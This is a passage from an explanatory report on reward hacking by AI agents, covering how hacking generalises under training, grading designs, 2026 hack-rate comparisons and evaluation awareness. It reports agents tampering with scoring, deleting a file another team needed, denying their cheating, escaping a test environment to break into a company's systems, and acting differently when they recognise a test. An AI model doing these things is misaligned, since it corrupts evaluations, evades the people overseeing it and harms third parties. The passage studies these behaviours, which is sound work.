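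A habit of cheating can also transfer between kinds of task. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes a set of 8,993 varied tasks for training and measuring reward hacking. After training on examples of hacking that did only minor harm, GPT-4.1's hack rate rose from 28% to 78% on tasks where hacking required significant harm. In another test, training on tasks without oversight raised the rate of hacking that involved evading oversight from 23% to 50%. The variety of tasks did not prevent this transfer, because the training examples all rewarded the same general behaviour. Training in environments where most loopholes fail or lead to a penalty might have a different effect.

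Checking each step is the most direct way to make cheating take repeated effort, because the agent has to either do the work or fake every step, not just the final result. If the checks differ, a trick that works on one may not work on the next. In Thaman's experiment, checking each step lowered the hack rate by about a third.

Partial credit reduces the gain from cheating by raising the reward for incomplete honest work. Suppose a test has ten checks, a model has honestly passed six of them, and an exploit that passes all ten costs 0.5. Under pass/fail scoring, the exploit raises the reward from 0 to 1, for a net gain of 0.5. If each check is worth 0.1, the exploit raises the reward only from 0.6 to 1, for a net loss of 0.1.

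But partial credit also rewards small cheats. If the model can fake one check worth 0.05, it gains 0.05 under partial credit, but under pass/fail scoring it gains nothing unless all the other checks pass. Partial credit therefore helps against one large exploit but hurts where many small ones are available. The three main experiments all scored answers as pass or fail, so they don't test this. The nearest evidence comes from the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, where a few weaknesses were reused across rubric criteria. This suggests that splitting a reward into parts doesn't necessarily make each part take new effort to game.

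### Hack rates in late 2026

The most recent comparison across developers is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which the company keeps private so that developers can't train on them. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and overstepping limits. In one run, an agent meant to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using.

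The table combines figures from the tracker with others from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Hack rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
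| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Of the 20 models, the seven with the lowest hack rates all came from OpenAI or Anthropic. The differences between developers are much too large to be chance, and they show that a capable model can be built without a high hack rate. But the scenarios don't vary how much effort cheating takes, so the tracker doesn't show whether the models with the lowest rates would still avoid cheating if the loophole were easier or the honest task harder.

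Other evidence from 2026 is less reassuring. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five frontier models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks had cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. InternetUA recounts that in the same month, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. This took far more work than opening a file two folders down, so high effort evidently does not always deter a capable agent.

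Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Anthropic previously rated it very low, and says it is now less certain because of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

A low hack rate can also mean that a model recognises the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a separate set of planted loopholes on which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although the two tied in Gray Swan's test. In one of these environments, adding a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour lowered Fable 5.2's rate from 34% to 7%, but lowered the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The author calls these results tentative because they come from a couple of days'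 work.

Anthropic's own tests show a similar pattern. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the card gives little detail about how this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

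Test awareness would especially distort a curve of hack rate against effort. A solution file in plain sight looks more like a trap than an accidental flaw does, so a model that avoids traps could cheat least where cheating is easiest. peralice saw some sign of this. Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most of the environments with planted loopholes, but it exploited the grader in a programming task with accidental flaws.
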